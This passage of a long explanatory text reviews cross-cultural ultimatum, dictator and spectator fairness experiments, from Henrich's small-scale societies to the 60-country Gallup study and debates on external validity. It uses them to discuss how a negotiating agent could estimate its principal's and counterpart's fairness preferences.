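| Orma, Kenya | 44% | 2 of 56 | none made |
| Au, Papua New Guinea | 43% | 8 of 30 | 1 of 1 |
| Gnau, Papua New Guinea | 38% | 10 of 25 | 3 of 6 |
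| Tsimane, Bolivia | 37% | 0 of 70 | 0 of 5 |
| Hadza, Tanzania | 33% | 13 of 55 | 9 of 21 |
| Machiguenga, Peru | 26% | 1 of 21 | 1 of 10 |
| Quichua, Ecuador | 25% | 0 of 14 | 0 of 3 |

The Hadza, Quichua and Machiguenga all made low offers, but the Hadza often refused them, while the other two groups accepted nearly all of them. An agent that had data only on offers would treat the three groups as alike, and would fail to predict that the Hadza are much more likely to refuse an offer of 20 per cent.

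The Au and Gnau refused offers above half about as often as offers below half. Fehr and Schmidt's model can't explain this, because it rules out refusals of more than half. To refuse 60 per cent, a responder would need a beta above 3. Henrich and colleagues suggest that local gift-giving customs explain the refusals. In Au and Gnau villages, anyone who accepts a gift has to repay it later, perhaps at a bad time or in a form she dislikes, and she ranks below the giver until she does. People therefore often turn down very large gifts.

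Such refusals also occur outside New Guinea. In the second round, people in six of the 14 non-student populations became more likely to refuse as offers rose above half, and in two populations about half or more refused an offer of the entire sum. In the earlier example, the agent responded to Ben's refusal by planning a larger offer. In these populations, an agent that kept raising its offer could end up offering more than people would accept.

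### Did proposers offer more than they had to?

For each group where the pattern of refusals allowed an estimate, Henrich and colleagues calculated which offer would have earned a proposer the most money. The average offer was higher than that amount in every such group, and clearly higher in about half. Proposers among the Hadza and the Sangu farmers of Tanzania came close to maximising their income.

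Fear of refusal could still explain much of the gap, because proposers had not seen the refusals that the researchers later counted. To test this, the researchers resampled their data 1,000 times, worked out the best offer each time, and noted the highest one for each group. The Machiguenga had offered 26 per cent when that figure was 25, the Orma 43 when it was 40, and the Achuar 42 when it was 30. Proposers may therefore have guessed the largest offer anyone might refuse and offered a little more.

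Ordinary dislike of risk is a much poorer explanation. It could explain the offers of the Shona in Zimbabwe only if a Shona proposer were indifferent between a 50% chance of $9 and a guaranteed 4 cents. The researchers also measured attitudes to risk among the Mapuche of Chile and the Sangu, and found that both groups liked gambles.

Three groups also played the dictator game, in which the recipient cannot refuse the offer. The Orma gave 31 per cent of the stake, the Hadza 20 and the Tsimane 32. These amounts were between 60 and 86 per cent of what each group had offered in the ultimatum game. In Fehr and Charness's review, dictators typically gave only about half as much as responders get in the ultimatum game. The Tsimane seem to have shared mostly because they wanted to.

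In the second round, the most profitable offer for the proposer was only 10 per cent in eight populations but 50 per cent in two. No adult population offered less than 25 per cent on average, so people in those eight generally gave away far more than they needed to.

### Markets and religion as explanations

Henrich and his colleagues think that people learn standards of fairness from the way they make a living. Those who hunt whales in crews need rules for dividing the catch, and those who trade with strangers need rules for treating strangers. In the first round, the team ranked each society on how much its economy depends on cooperation beyond the family, and on an index that combined market exchange, settlement size and political complexity. A regression on the two rankings gave

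average offer = 0.261 + 0.021 · cooperation + 0.012 · markets

The Machiguenga scored 1 for cooperation and 4.5 for markets, so the formula predicts an offer of 34 per cent. Lamalera scored 7 and 9, for a prediction of 52 per cent. The actual averages were 26 and 57, so the formula gets the order right but understates the difference. The two rankings account for 47 per cent of the variation between societies, after an adjustment for the small number of societies. (The 2001 paper reported 68 per cent with a simpler measure of markets.)

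The rankings were subjective. The field researchers stood in a line and swapped places until each agreed that their society was in the right position relative to its neighbours. The market exchange ranking also correlated with the rankings for political complexity (0.91) and for how often people deal with strangers (0.93). With so few societies, a regression can't show which of these matters.

For the second round, the team measured a community's market integration as the average percentage of calories that its households buy. It ranged from zero among the Hadza to 100 in Accra and Missouri. Henrich also recorded whether each person followed a world religion (Islam or Christianity), because such religions might teach people to treat strangers fairly. The table gives the estimated change in offers, in percentage points of the stake, with other characteristics held constant.

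| Game | Buying all food instead of none | Following a world religion |
|---|---|---|
| Dictator | +17 | +6 |
| Ultimatum | +10 | +10 |
| Third-party punishment | +11 | +0.5 |

The market result is fairly robust. It appeared in all three games and held after controlling for age, sex, education, income, wealth, household size, community size and continent. The religion result is much weaker. About 89 per cent of participants followed a world religion, and the others lived in only a few of the populations. When Henrich compared people only with others on the same continent, the effect of religion on offers disappeared.

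Neither result shows what causes fairness, because markets and religions weren't randomly assigned to villages. The 2005 report says it can't establish the direction of causation. Trade may teach people to deal fairly with strangers, or people who already do so may find it easier to trade. Henrich's theory is that markets and fairness norms developed together, which would produce the same correlation.

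Comparisons within societies also give little evidence that trade directly affects individuals' offers. In six groups from the first round, wage workers made much the same ultimatum offers as their neighbours, and they clearly offered more only among the Orma. Across five Tsimane villages, distance from the market town made no difference to offers, although a person's village was the best predictor of what they offered. If markets matter, they probably do so through norms shared by the whole community, including members who don't trade.

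An agent therefore learns less about an individual from these results than the averages suggest. Market integration explains 52 per cent of the variation in average dictator offers across the 15 populations, but the full regression explains only about 10 per cent of the variation among individual dictators. Refusals are somewhat easier to predict. In the second round, 34 per cent of the variation in people's acceptance thresholds lay between populations. Adding age, sex, education, household size, income and wealth raised the explained share to 41.5 per cent, so more than half of the variation would remain unexplained even if the agent knew all of this about Ben.

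### What predicts refusals and punishment

People in market societies make larger offers, but an agent can't infer from this that they also refuse more. In the ultimatum game, greater market integration was associated with slightly lower minimum acceptable offers, and this association appeared only when Henrich held community size constant.

He found that community size mattered much more. As it rises from 50 people to 5,000, the most common threshold predicted by the regression rises from zero to half the stake. The proposed reason is that gossip can keep people honest in a small camp, whereas a large village needs its members to punish strangers. But Marlowe, Berbesque and colleagues (2010), most of whom had also worked on Henrich's study, found in *The 'spiteful' origins of human cooperation* that although smaller societies gave less in the dictator game, they were no less likely to refuse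 offers in the ultimatum game. Until this conflict is resolved, an agent shouldn't lower its offer just because Ben lives in a small village.

Willingness to punish on someone else's behalf varied just as widely. When a proposer gave nothing, about 28 per cent of third players among the Tsimane and Hadza paid to punish, compared with over 90 per cent among the Gusii and Maragoli of Kenya. Populations that punished more also gave more in the dictator game, by roughly 2 to 3 percentage points for every 10-point increase in the average threshold for punishing. Later work also fits a widespread tendency with large local differences. ASU News' *A universal human psychological response* (2020) describes experiments with children aged 4 to 14 in six societies, in which third-party punishment developed similarly and responded to social norms. Garfield, Fiorio and colleagues state their conclusion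 in their title, *Third-party punishment is common across human societies but varies with socioecology*.

### Objections and replies

Some of the samples were tiny, with ten pairs in each of the two Mongolian groups. Henrich and colleagues reply that their average of 38 pairs per society was larger than the 29 in the best-known comparison of students, and that giving larger samples more weight hardly changed the regression. That is a fair defence of the overall pattern, but an agent needs the figures for a particular society, and these can be unreliable. In 2001 the team listed two refusals in 13 games for the Quichua and none for the Achuar, but in 2005 it listed two for the Achuar and none for the Quichua. The researcher had paired members of the two groups at random, so the team may have sorted refusals in the earlier table by the group of the person who made the offer.

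Differences between experimenters are harder to rule out as an explanation for the variation between groups. The best evidence against this is that the same researcher, using the same methods, often found large differences between groups. Quichua proposers offered 25 per cent and Achuar proposers 43, although they live together, intermarry and faced the same mix of responders. Henrich and colleagues also point out that differences in wording usually change students' offers by at most 10 per cent of the sum. This argument is weaker, because they also cite experiments in which a cue that strongly affected Chinese or Japanese students had no effect on Canadians or Americans. The second round of experiments is more convincing, because the Au, Hadza and Tsimane largely repeated their unusual behaviour when researchers used a fixed script.

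The game may also have reminded people of a local custom, so that their choices reflect the custom rather than a general sense of fairness. Aché hunters leave their catch outside camp for others to find and share, while Hadza hunters sometimes wait until dark to sneak meat home. In keeping with these customs, the Aché made generous offers in the ultimatum game and the Hadza tended to make low ones. The Aché offers are hard to interpret, however, because the experimenter had himself compared the game to sharing meat.

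The clearest evidence for this comes from the Orma. They called a common-pot game the *harambee* game, after the collections they hold for roads and schools. Wealthier households are supposed to give more to a harambee, and wealthier Orma did give more to the pot. Wealth made no difference to their ultimatum offers, which they hadn't connected with the custom. Henrich and colleagues accept that general dispositions and specific customs may both influence how people play. An agent that learned an Orma principal's preferences from one game could therefore mispredict them in the other, much as happened with the students at Royal Holloway.

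The Psychologist reports that the evolutionary psychologist John Tooby warned against reading too much into anonymous games, because people in ancestral societies lived in small groups where everyone knew each other. He was criticizing a theory about how punishment evolved, but his objection also limits what an agent can conclude from such games about a village where most bargains are between acquaintances. Henrich largely agrees that the games measure norms for dealing with people outside lasting relationships.

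The team chose these societies for their variety, from places where experienced anthropologists could work, and not at random. We therefore can't use the eight populations where the best offer was 10 per cent to estimate how common such populations are. Fewer than one in five Machiguenga and Mapuche players was a woman, though the second round drew adults at random within most communities.

### WEIRD samples and comparisons between countries

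These experiments became part of a wider argument about participants from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies, or WEIRD for short. The argument is that researchers had taken the habits of an unusual group for human nature. Similar results from students in several countries seemed to confirm that fairness was universal, but the students had much in common wherever they lived. (How students differ from other adults in their own countries is a separate question, which a later section takes up.)

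The agent would still learn very little about Ben's fairness preferences from knowing that he is not from a WEIRD society. The Aché offered 48 per cent on average, the same as Henrich's students in Los Angeles, while the Quichua offered about half that. A single prior for all non-WEIRD societies would again treat very different societies as if they were alike.

Meta-analyses combine experiments from many countries, so they could in principle show how results vary between them, but few have tried. Marini and Ulivieri (2024), in *Meta-analyses in Economic Psychology*, searched seven journals and found 103 meta-analyses, of which only 25 considered where the data came from. Just six related the results to measures of a country's culture or economic development. These include the 2004 meta-analysis of ultimatum games by Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, and a 2021 one by Cochard and colleagues.

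Marini and Ulivieri reanalysed dictator games in this way and found that a country's level of individualism predicts giving, after controls for economic development and cultural diversity. But they caution that national scores assume a culture changes slowly, that culture is hard to separate from other differences between countries, and that the most popular scores come from surveys of IBM employees. They also note that large countries such as India contain many cultures, so applying a national average to a person can be an ecological fallacy, which means assuming that what is true of a group is true of its members. The relevant group can be as small as a village, as it is among the Tsimane.

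### Using one society's thresholds in another

Suppose the agent is splitting the $1,000 bonus in a new society and starts with Fehr and Schmidt's four types. By the threshold formula, anyone with an alpha above 0.125 refuses an offer of $100, so the agent expects 70 per cent of people to refuse it. In four of the second-round populations, more than 60 per cent did refuse a 10 per cent share, so the prediction is reasonable there. But among the Tsimane, Shuar, Samburu, Yasawa islanders and the people of Isanga village, fewer than 15 per cent refused. In those five places, the agent's usual offer of $333 would leave its principal with at most $667, while an offer of $100 would leave at least $765 on average.

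An agent that learned its thresholds in one of the five places would make the more damaging mistake. If it offered $100 in one of the four stricter populations, responders would reject more than six offers in ten, and its principal would average less than $360. An even split would earn her close to $500 if nearly everyone accepted it.

If the agent thinks both kinds of population are equally likely, offering $100 has a higher expected return than offering half, at about $562 against $500. But if one local person turns down an offer of a tenth, the probability of a strict population rises from 50 to 80 per cent, using refusal rates of 15 and 60 per cent. The expected return on offering $100 then falls to $441, and the even split becomes the better choice.

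These figures cover only money. Tsimane players gave away 32 per cent in the dictator game. A delegate that offered a Tsimane counterpart $100 because he would probably accept it might therefore be offering far less than its Tsimane principal would have given him without being asked.

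## What 65,000 people in 60 countries accept as fair

Most of the experiments so far divided money that nobody had earned. In *Attitudes to inequality*, Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2022) point out that people with very different ideas of fairness will all choose equality in such experiments. Ana and Ben worked for their bonus, so a delegate that assumes Ana wants equality may be wrong about her preferences.

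### Three fairness views

A fairness view is a person's opinion of which inequalities are fair. An egalitarian thinks none are. A meritocrat accepts inequality that comes from performance but not from luck. A libertarian accepts both, as long as nobody broke the rules.

Almås and colleagues express each view as the amount m that person i considers her fair share of a total X. She has produced a_i units, each earning a price p_i that she can't control, and the other person has produced a_j units, each earning a price p_j.

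Egalitarian: m = X / 2

Meritocratic: m = X · a_i / (a_i + a_j)

Libertarian: m = X · a_i · p_i / (a_i · p_i + a_j · p_j)

Suppose Ana designed six pages of a website and Ben four. The client happens to like the topics Ana was given by chance, and sets the bonus at $120 for each of her pages and $70 for each of his, for a total of $1,000. An egalitarian Ana would consider $500 her fair share, a meritocratic Ana $600 and a libertarian Ana $720.

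### Americans and Norwegians as spectators

People who divide money between themselves and someone else may take more than they think is fair. Researchers can avoid this by asking a spectator with no stake to divide money between two other people. In a 2000 experiment by James Konow, students in Los Angeles acted as spectators for pairs of people who had done a task, and divided the earnings roughly in proportion to what each person had produced.

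Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden, in *Cutthroat capitalism versus cuddly socialism*, put the same kind of decision to the general public. They hired 1,334 workers online and paired them so that one worker in each pair would get $6 for an assignment and the other nothing. They then recruited 1,000 spectators in the United States and 1,000 in Norway, and let each one decide how much of the $6 to move from one worker to the other. Each spectator was in one of three treatments, chosen at random:

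- Luck: a lottery decided which worker got the $6.
- Merit: the more productive worker got the $6.
- Efficiency: a lottery decided, and for every $2 the spectator took from the winner, the loser received only $1.

If the workers end up with x and y, the inequality is

e = |x − y| / (x + y)

The inequality measure is 0 for an even split and 1 if one worker gets everything. The researchers call it a Gini coefficient, although for two people the usual Gini formula gives half this number.

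Across the three treatments, American spectators accepted average inequality of 0.43, and Norwegians accepted 0.24. Americans accepted about 0.20 more inequality under merit than under luck, and Norwegians about 0.15 more. The cost of redistribution had no significant effect on Americans' choices and only a weakly significant effect on Norwegians'.

Since each spectator made a single decision, nobody can tell what view any one of them held. An American who split a lottery prize evenly could be an egalitarian or a meritocrat. But random assignment makes the treatment groups alike on average, so comparing them gives the share of people with each view:

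Egalitarians = share who split evenly under merit

Libertarians = share who accept inequality under luck

Meritocrats = share who accept inequality under merit − share who accept it under luck

Almås and colleagues estimate that 37.5 per cent of Americans are meritocrats. For example, if 80 per cent of the merit group let the better worker keep more and 42.5 per cent of the luck group let the lottery winner keep more, the difference of 37.5 percentage points would be the share of meritocrats. The 42.5 per cent would be libertarians, and the 20 per cent of the merit group who split evenly would be egalitarians. Norway had only slightly more meritocrats than the United States, at 42.5 per cent. The main difference was that Norway had more egalitarians and fewer libertarians.

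The subtraction assumes that anyone who accepts inequality from luck would also accept it from performance. If some people would accept a lottery's result but feel sorry for a slow worker, the calculation counts too few meritocrats and too many egalitarians. Some spectators also let a lottery winner keep more than half but not everything, which fits none of the views exactly. This is probably why the three views describe only 87 per cent of spectators.

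An agent that can ask Ana two questions doesn't have this problem. Suppose it uses the example shares as its prior, and Ana splits a lottery prize evenly between two strangers. She can't be a libertarian, and there is a 65 per cent chance she is a meritocrat. If she then gives more to the better of two workers, the agent can be fairly sure she is a meritocrat.

The agent still doesn't know how much more Ana thinks the better worker deserves. If meritocrats account for the whole difference between the luck and merit treatments, the average American meritocrat gave the better worker about $4.60 of the $6, and the average Norwegian one about $4.10. The proportional formula may not describe meritocrats well. In NHH's *Fairness in Winner-Take-All Competitions*, Bartling, Cappelen and colleagues asked more than 7,000 Americans to divide earnings between the winner of a competition and the runner-up.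 About a third left the winner with everything. Spectators accepted more inequality from performance than from luck even when the winner was ahead by the smallest possible margin, where the formula would justify almost no inequality. So if Ana finished slightly more pages than Ben, she may expect a much larger share.

### The 60-country experiment

Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment with more than 65,000 people in 60 countries for *Fairness Across the World*, which the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published online in September 2026. Draft slides with the same title (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2020) describe the design and give most of the detailed results below. Later versions may have revised some of these results.

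The spectators took part through the 2018 Gallup World Poll, which interviews representative samples. Each country had at least 1,000 spectators, with more than 3,600 in China and 3,000 in India. The 60 countries have about 80 per cent of the world's population. The workers all came from one online marketplace, whatever the spectator's country, and the researchers adjusted the $6 for local prices. They published their analysis plan before they looked at any data.

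Spectators had only three options this time:

| Option | Luck and merit | Efficiency | Inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it as it is | $6 / $0 | $6 / $0 | 1 |
| Redistribute some | $4.50 / $1.50 | $3.60 / $1.20 | 0.5 |
| Equalise | $3 / $3 | $2 / $2 | 0 |

The inequality values are the same in every treatment, so average inequality changes only if people choose differently.

Spectators accepted 0.259 more inequality when performance rather than luck decided the earnings. They accepted only 0.050 more when redistribution was costly, even though equalising then wasted a third of the money. Almås and colleagues found that this cost increased the inequality spectators accepted in only about a third of the countries. After controlling for country, none of the personal characteristics they measured, including sex, age, education and income, was associated with a difference of more than 0.015.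 An agent would therefore predict a spectator's choice far better from how the money was earned than from her age or income.

Il Sole 24 Ore's *A global geography of justice*, a newspaper column on the 2025 version, gives worldwide averages of 0.366 under luck, 0.678 under merit and 0.417 when redistribution is costly. The effect of cost agrees with the slides, but the effect of merit, 0.312, is larger than in the slides. In both sources, the effect of merit is at least five times that of cost.

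The column also reports that about 50 per cent of people are meritocrats, 30 per cent egalitarians and just under 20 per cent libertarians. These shares are hard to reconcile with its own averages, so an agent shouldn't use them as its prior. Nobody can choose an inequality above 1, so an average of 0.366 under luck means that at least 37 per cent of that group accepted some inequality. If 30 per cent of people split evenly under merit, the subtraction above (70 minus at least 37) leaves at most 33 per cent who can be meritocrats.

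### Where countries disagree

The table ranks eight of the 60 countries using the charts in the slides. In the first two columns, a rank of 1 goes to the country that accepted the least inequality. In the last column, it goes to the country where performance made the least difference.

| Country | Inequality from luck | Inequality from performance | Difference between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1 | 9 | 57 |
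| Canada | 2 | 42 | 60 |
| Egypt | 5 | 23 | 54 |
| United States | 28 | 57 | 50 |
| Germany | 37 | 29 | 28 |
| Bangladesh | 40 | 1 | 3 |
| India | 58 | 36 | 1 |
| China | 60 | 58 | 2 |

People in different countries disagree mostly about luck. Canadian and Chinese spectators both let the better worker keep a lot more, but Canadians took away much of a lottery winner's money and Chinese spectators usually didn't. Norwegians' dislike of inequality also depends heavily on its source. In Science Norway's *Which inequalities do people think are okay?*, Tungodden says Norway is meritocratic, not egalitarian.

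The share of meritocrats tends to be higher in richer countries. Its correlation with log national income per person is 0.62, so income accounts for about 38 per cent of the variation between countries. Almås and colleagues conclude that meritocrats are most common in the Western world, and the table broadly supports this. But performance made more difference in Egypt than in the United States, and Germany ranks in the lower half.

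China and India have the most libertarians, according to Science Norway. AlphaGalileo's *Luck or merit?*, a press release that quotes Almås, reports that most people in both countries opposed redistributing gains that came from luck. But a column in Il Sole 24 Ore reports that only 35 to 40 per cent of people in China accept such gains. The press release is probably more reliable, given the problems with the column's other figures.

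The reason for this acceptance is less clear. Tungodden suggests that people may interpret "luck" differently, since in some cultures everything that happens has a meaning. A spectator who believes that a lottery winner somehow deserved to win may be applying a meritocratic principle, although the experiment counts her as a libertarian. The difference between countries also appeared in a later experiment, described in *Fair or Unfair?* (Urban, 2025), in which more than 6,000 adults in Shanghai and Norway could redistribute a reward between two children who had done the same task. Norwegians were again far more inclined to equalise.

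### Beliefs about where the money came from

The researchers told spectators how the workers had earned the money. Outside an experiment, people must judge this themselves, and two meritocrats who disagree about the facts will want to divide the money differently. The researchers therefore also used the Gallup survey to ask people why the rich in their country are richer than the poor, and whether the government should reduce the difference.

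People who chose less inequality in the experiment were more likely to want the government to redistribute. So were people who thought inequality comes from luck, family background, crime or selfishness, while those who credited hard work wanted less redistribution. Fairness views were uncorrelated with beliefs about the causes of inequality, so neither can be used to infer the other. Around the world, people thought luck plays a larger part in inequality than merit.

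These correlations don't show what causes what. People in more unequal countries also accepted more inequality in the experiment. They may have got used to it, or their tolerance may be one reason their countries are unequal.

Ana and Ben could have the same kind of disagreement. Suppose both are meritocrats, but Ana believes she did 60 per cent of the work and Ben believes he did 55 per cent. She thinks she should get $600 and he thinks he should get $550, so together they claim $150 more than the $1,000 available. Such disagreements are probably common, because Almås and colleagues find evidence that people's beliefs about inequality are self-serving. If Ana's agent took Ben's demand as a sign of a high alpha, it would raise its offer. It might do better to go through the project files with Ben's agent and work out who made what.

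An even split can be the wrong choice for an agent that knows nothing about its principal. In the example with the ten pages, it would give a meritocratic Ana $100 less than she considers fair. If the bonus had been a prize draw, she would probably think half was fair. The agent therefore has to find out both how the money came about and which inequalities she accepts.

### What spectators would give up

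A spectator gives up nothing, so her choice shows what she considers fair but not how much it matters to her. The efficiency treatment doesn't show this either, because the wasted $2 comes out of the workers' pay.

The model that Almås and colleagues use makes the problem precise. If redistribution is costless and Ana keeps y of the total X, her utility is

V = y − f · (y − m)² / (2X)

Here f is the weight she puts on fairness. Setting the derivative to zero shows that she does best by keeping

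y = m + X / f

or everything, if that would come to more than X. If she divides the $1,000 herself and f is 10, she keeps $100 more than she considers fair, and if f is 4, she keeps $250 more. As a spectator she would make the same choice in both cases, because her own money isn't involved.

The agent can't infer both her m and her f from how she divides her own bonus alone. If she keeps $600, she may be an egalitarian with an f of 10, or a meritocrat who did 60 per cent of the work and wants exactly her fair share. The agent can distinguish these cases by first asking her to divide money between two strangers who did unequal amounts of work. If she splits it evenly, her m is $500, and keeping $600 of her own bonus implies an f of 10.

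An experiment with Norwegian 15-year-olds suggests that the two are separate. As spectators, teenagers from families with low income and education were more likely to equalise the earnings of two workers who had produced different amounts. All the teenagers then divided 100 kroner between themselves and another participant, after each had earned half. Family background made no difference to how much they gave. On average, they gave more than a quarter of the money but less than half.

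Knowing Ben's fairness view therefore isn't enough to predict whether he will refuse an offer. He may be convinced he deserves $400 and still take $300, because refusing would leave him with nothing.

Hufe and Weishaar (2025), in *Just Cheap Talk?*, found that high stakes did not significantly change measured fairness preferences, and that survey questions about realistic scenarios were informative even without payment. They also found that most people hold intermediate positions rather than strictly egalitarian or libertarian ones. An agent might therefore ask Ana about several divisions and estimate how much weight she gives to performance and luck, instead of assigning her to one of three types.

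### How an extra option changes the answer

In *Context and Preferences for Equality in the Spectator Game*, Telle and Tjøtta (2023) tested whether spectators' choices depend on how the experimenter presents the decision. They recruited 206 American spectators online and showed each a pair of workers who had both chosen a lottery ticket over a smaller guaranteed payment. One worker had won 400 points, worth $4, and the other had won nothing.

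In the first version, spectators typed how many points to give the loser, and could type zero. In the second, they first chose between "I want to redistribute" and "I do not want to redistribute", and only those who wanted to redistribute then typed a number. Spectators could choose any division in both versions.

| Result | Type a number | Choose whether to redistribute first |
|---|---|---|
| Gave the loser nothing | 12.3% | 38.0% |
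| Split evenly | 41.5% | 31.0% |
| Gave the loser everything | 12% | 1% |
| Average inequality | 0.42 | 0.56 |

The extra question tripled the number of libertarians, if that means people who leave a lottery winner with everything. Telle and Tjøtta suggest that the first choice may have let people avoid an awkward decision, given them a moment to reflect, or hinted that the experimenter thought it proper not to interfere. They also suggest that some people may have wanted to save time. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, so it doesn't show which version comes closer to people's real views.

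This result matters for the 60-country experiment because that experiment's menu also had an explicit option to leave the earnings as they were. A different menu might have produced fewer libertarians in every country. The effect of performance is more certain, since spectators in the luck and merit treatments had the same options and still chose very differently. Comparisons between countries are somewhat less certain. If Chinese spectators are more reluctant than Norwegians to change strangers' pay when the menu explicitly lets them leave it alone, part of the gap between the countries reflects that reluctance rather than a different view of luck.

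An agent that asks Ana to divide money between strangers could vary the question in the same way. If she leaves a lottery winner with everything when "leave it as it is" is an option, but splits the prize when she has to type an amount, her answers give the agent very little evidence about whether she thinks inequality due to luck is fair.

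## From laboratory participants to populations and everyday settings

The 60-country experiment is one of the few fairness experiments to draw its spectators from whole populations. But those spectators were answering an interviewer's question about $6 that belonged to strangers, while the agent needs to predict what Ben will do with an offer of $300 for work he did himself. External validity is the extent to which a result holds for other people, stakes and settings, and a representative sample helps only with other people.

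### Why a laboratory might make people look generous

Levitt and List (2007), in *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal about the Real World?*, urge great caution in applying results from games to ordinary life. In their model, a person chooses an action a to maximise

U = M(a, v, n, s) + W(a, v)

W is the effect of an action on a person's wealth, and M is its moral payoff, which is negative if she feels she is doing something wrong. The stake is v, the strength of the social norm against the action is n, and how closely others are watching is s. Someone who eats alone in a town she will never visit again doesn't gain any wealth by tipping, but she may tip anyway because of M. On a first date s is higher, so she probably tips more.

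Levitt and List argue that a laboratory raises scrutiny (s) well above its usual level, because participants know that a researcher is recording and studying their behavior. Stakes are usually low, so wealth (W) matters less than it would in business. Participants have also chosen to take part, and the game lacks the context of a real transaction. Chicago Booth's *The Science of Economics* explains that an experimenter controls the payoffs and instructions but not the experiences participants bring. All this could make people look more generous than they are elsewhere, although Levitt and List also describe cases where the laboratory may understate social preferences.

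They add that people outside the laboratory can ask friends or experts for advice, and may face someone who has designed the situation to exploit their habits. If AI agents take part in the negotiation, Ben could get such advice or face such exploitation.

Falk and Heckman (2009), in *Lab Experiments are a Major Source of Knowledge in the Social Sciences*, reply that many such objections are misguided and that researchers should run more laboratory experiments. Fehr and Charness point out that experimenters can bring missing factors such as reputation, merit and entitlement into the laboratory, or remove anonymity, and study each under controlled conditions. In a 2011 reply, Colin Camerer argued that no replicated evidence showed laboratory results failing to generalise when the experiment closely matched the field setting.

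The two sides disagree partly because they want different things from an experiment. Levitt and List accept that generalisability may not matter to someone testing a general theory, but it matters a great deal to an agent about to make Ben an offer.

### Students and the general public

The evidence suggests that the general public is less selfish than the students who volunteer for laboratory games, so the use of student volunteers doesn't seem to explain why people look generous in those games. Fehr and Charness conclude that a considerable majority of people in the broader population are averse to inequality or altruistic, and that only a minority are predominantly selfish. Epper, Senn and Fehr found an inequality-averse type in the general population that was missing among students, and they think age and education probably explain the difference.

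Experiments on students may underestimate how many people would refuse a low offer. Nunnari and Pozzi found similar average alphas for students and other adults, but this doesn't contradict the point, because groups with similar averages can contain different mixes of types. Self-selection could still matter, since representative samples also contain only people who agreed to take part.

The general public may also be the wrong comparison. Fehr and Charness cite evidence that social preferences influence people's choice of occupation, including whether they enter fields more prone to morally problematic behaviour. If Ben negotiates for a living, he may differ from the average adult as much as a student does.

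### Very large sums

Levitt and List expect wealth to matter more as stakes rise, but they note that this need not happen, because moral concern about an unfair act can grow too.

Suppose Ben has an alpha of 0.5 and Ana offers him 20 per cent of $100. He would get $20 but be $60 behind her, which carries a penalty equivalent to $30, so he refuses. If the penalty grows in proportion to the gap, as in Fehr and Schmidt's model, he also refuses $200 out of $1,000, because the penalty is then $300. But if it grows with the square root of the gap, it rises from $30 to only about $95, and he accepts the $200.

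Most experiments seemed to support the linear version. In the Indonesian experiment that Cameron (1995) reported in *Raising the Stakes in the Ultimatum Game*, responders seemed as willing to refuse a given percentage at high stakes as at low stakes, and proposers became slightly more generous as the stakes rose.

Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues (2011), in *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games*, suspected that such experiments had produced too few low offers to detect a change in refusal rates. Low offers are needed because almost everyone accepts half, whatever the stakes. Fewer than 4 per cent of the offers that Fehr and Schmidt pooled were below 20 per cent of the sum. At that rate, an experiment with 50 pairs would produce only about two such offers, too few to compare refusal rates at different stakes.

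Andersen and colleagues ran the ultimatum game in poor villages in Northeast India, with stakes from 20 to 20,000 rupees and a design that encouraged low offers. They found that people were less likely to refuse the same percentage of the total when the stakes were high. According to *On Varying the Stakes in Ultimatum Games (2011)* (2015), a blog summary of the experiment, responders refused more than a quarter of offers at the second-highest stake but only one of 24 at the highest.

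This supports Levitt and List on refusals, but an agent should apply it cautiously. With only 24 offers at the highest stake, the true refusal rate there could be as high as 21 per cent. Responders also refused many offers at the second-highest stake. A $1,000 bonus is probably not large enough to make Ben accept an offer he finds insulting, especially if he earns that much in a few days. If the two designers were selling a company for several million dollars, the agent would have more reason to expect Ben to accept a low percentage.

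High stakes don't generally eliminate fairness preferences. Fehr and Charness note that many kinds of unselfish behaviour have appeared in experiments with stakes of up to $10,000.

### The same people outside the laboratory

A game might not predict how people behave outside it, even with the right participants and stakes. To test this, researchers have to observe the same people both in the game and outside it. Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez (2015), in *On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games*, recruited 363 people from a pool of mostly current and former students in London and asked each to come in on three days of the same week.

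On the first day, participants reported how often they had done things such as giving to charity or carrying a stranger's belongings. On the second day, they played seven games, including versions of the dictator and ultimatum games. On the third day, they did an unrelated task and collected £30 in notes and coins, so that everyone had change. As they left, a research assistant approached each of them with one of five requests.

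| Request | People approached | Agreed or gave something |
|---|---|---|
| Help carry two boxes to the basement | 50 | 88% |
| Lend a phone for a quick call | 44 | 70% |
| Give to a children's charity | 59 | 58% |
| Give to an environmental charity | 73 | 33% |
| Give to the laboratory's research | 48 | 50% |

Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez calculated 48 correlations between decisions in the games and responses to these requests. Only one was statistically significant, although chance alone would produce two or three. Game decisions were also only weakly correlated with what people said about their past behaviour, with no correlation above 0.2. Yet two thirds of the correlations among the game decisions were significant, so participants weren't simply choosing at random.

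The experiment is better at ruling out strong links than weak ones. With about 50 people per request, a correlation has to reach roughly 0.28 to be statistically significant, or about 0.4 for decisions that only half of the participants made. Each person also received only one request, and a single yes or no is a noisy measure of how helpful someone is.

The responses in the ultimatum game seem to have been noisy too. In one version, every participant responded to an offer of £5 out of £10, and about 14 per cent refused it. Neither selfishness nor inequality aversion can explain refusing an even split. Some people may have misunderstood the game. Others may not have taken it seriously, because the offer came from an earlier session and only one participant was matched with the person who had made it.

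For the version published in 2019, Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez added a meta-analysis of earlier comparisons. Wang and Navarro-Martinez (2023) report in *Bridging the gap between the economics lab and the field* that 39.7 per cent of the correlations in the papers it covered were significant and that the average correlation was 0.14. Even this average may be too high if researchers were less likely to publish papers that found no link. Suppose an agent knows only that Ana was more generous than most people in a game, and predicts that she will be more generous than most people elsewhere. If both kinds of generosity follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.14 means the agent will be right about 54 or 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss.

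These results seriously undermine the use of one game as a general test of character. They are less conclusive about bargaining, because none of the five requests in London involved negotiating. Navarro-Martinez and Pirla (2025), in *Searching for the external validity of social preference games*, studied which everyday settings researchers expect the games to represent. They used a language model to classify claims in hundreds of economics papers. Of the 75 papers that used the ultimatum game and mentioned an everyday setting, 35 per cent mentioned negotiations and 4 per cent mentioned charity.

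Navarro-Martinez and Pirla describe research on external validity as still at an early stage. One difficulty is that researchers seldom say in advance what a game should predict. If a game doesn't correlate with some behaviour outside the laboratory, they can say it was never meant to represent that behaviour, and if it does, they can easily think of an analogy to explain the correlation. An agent's developer could avoid this by writing down which negotiations a game should predict before looking at the results.

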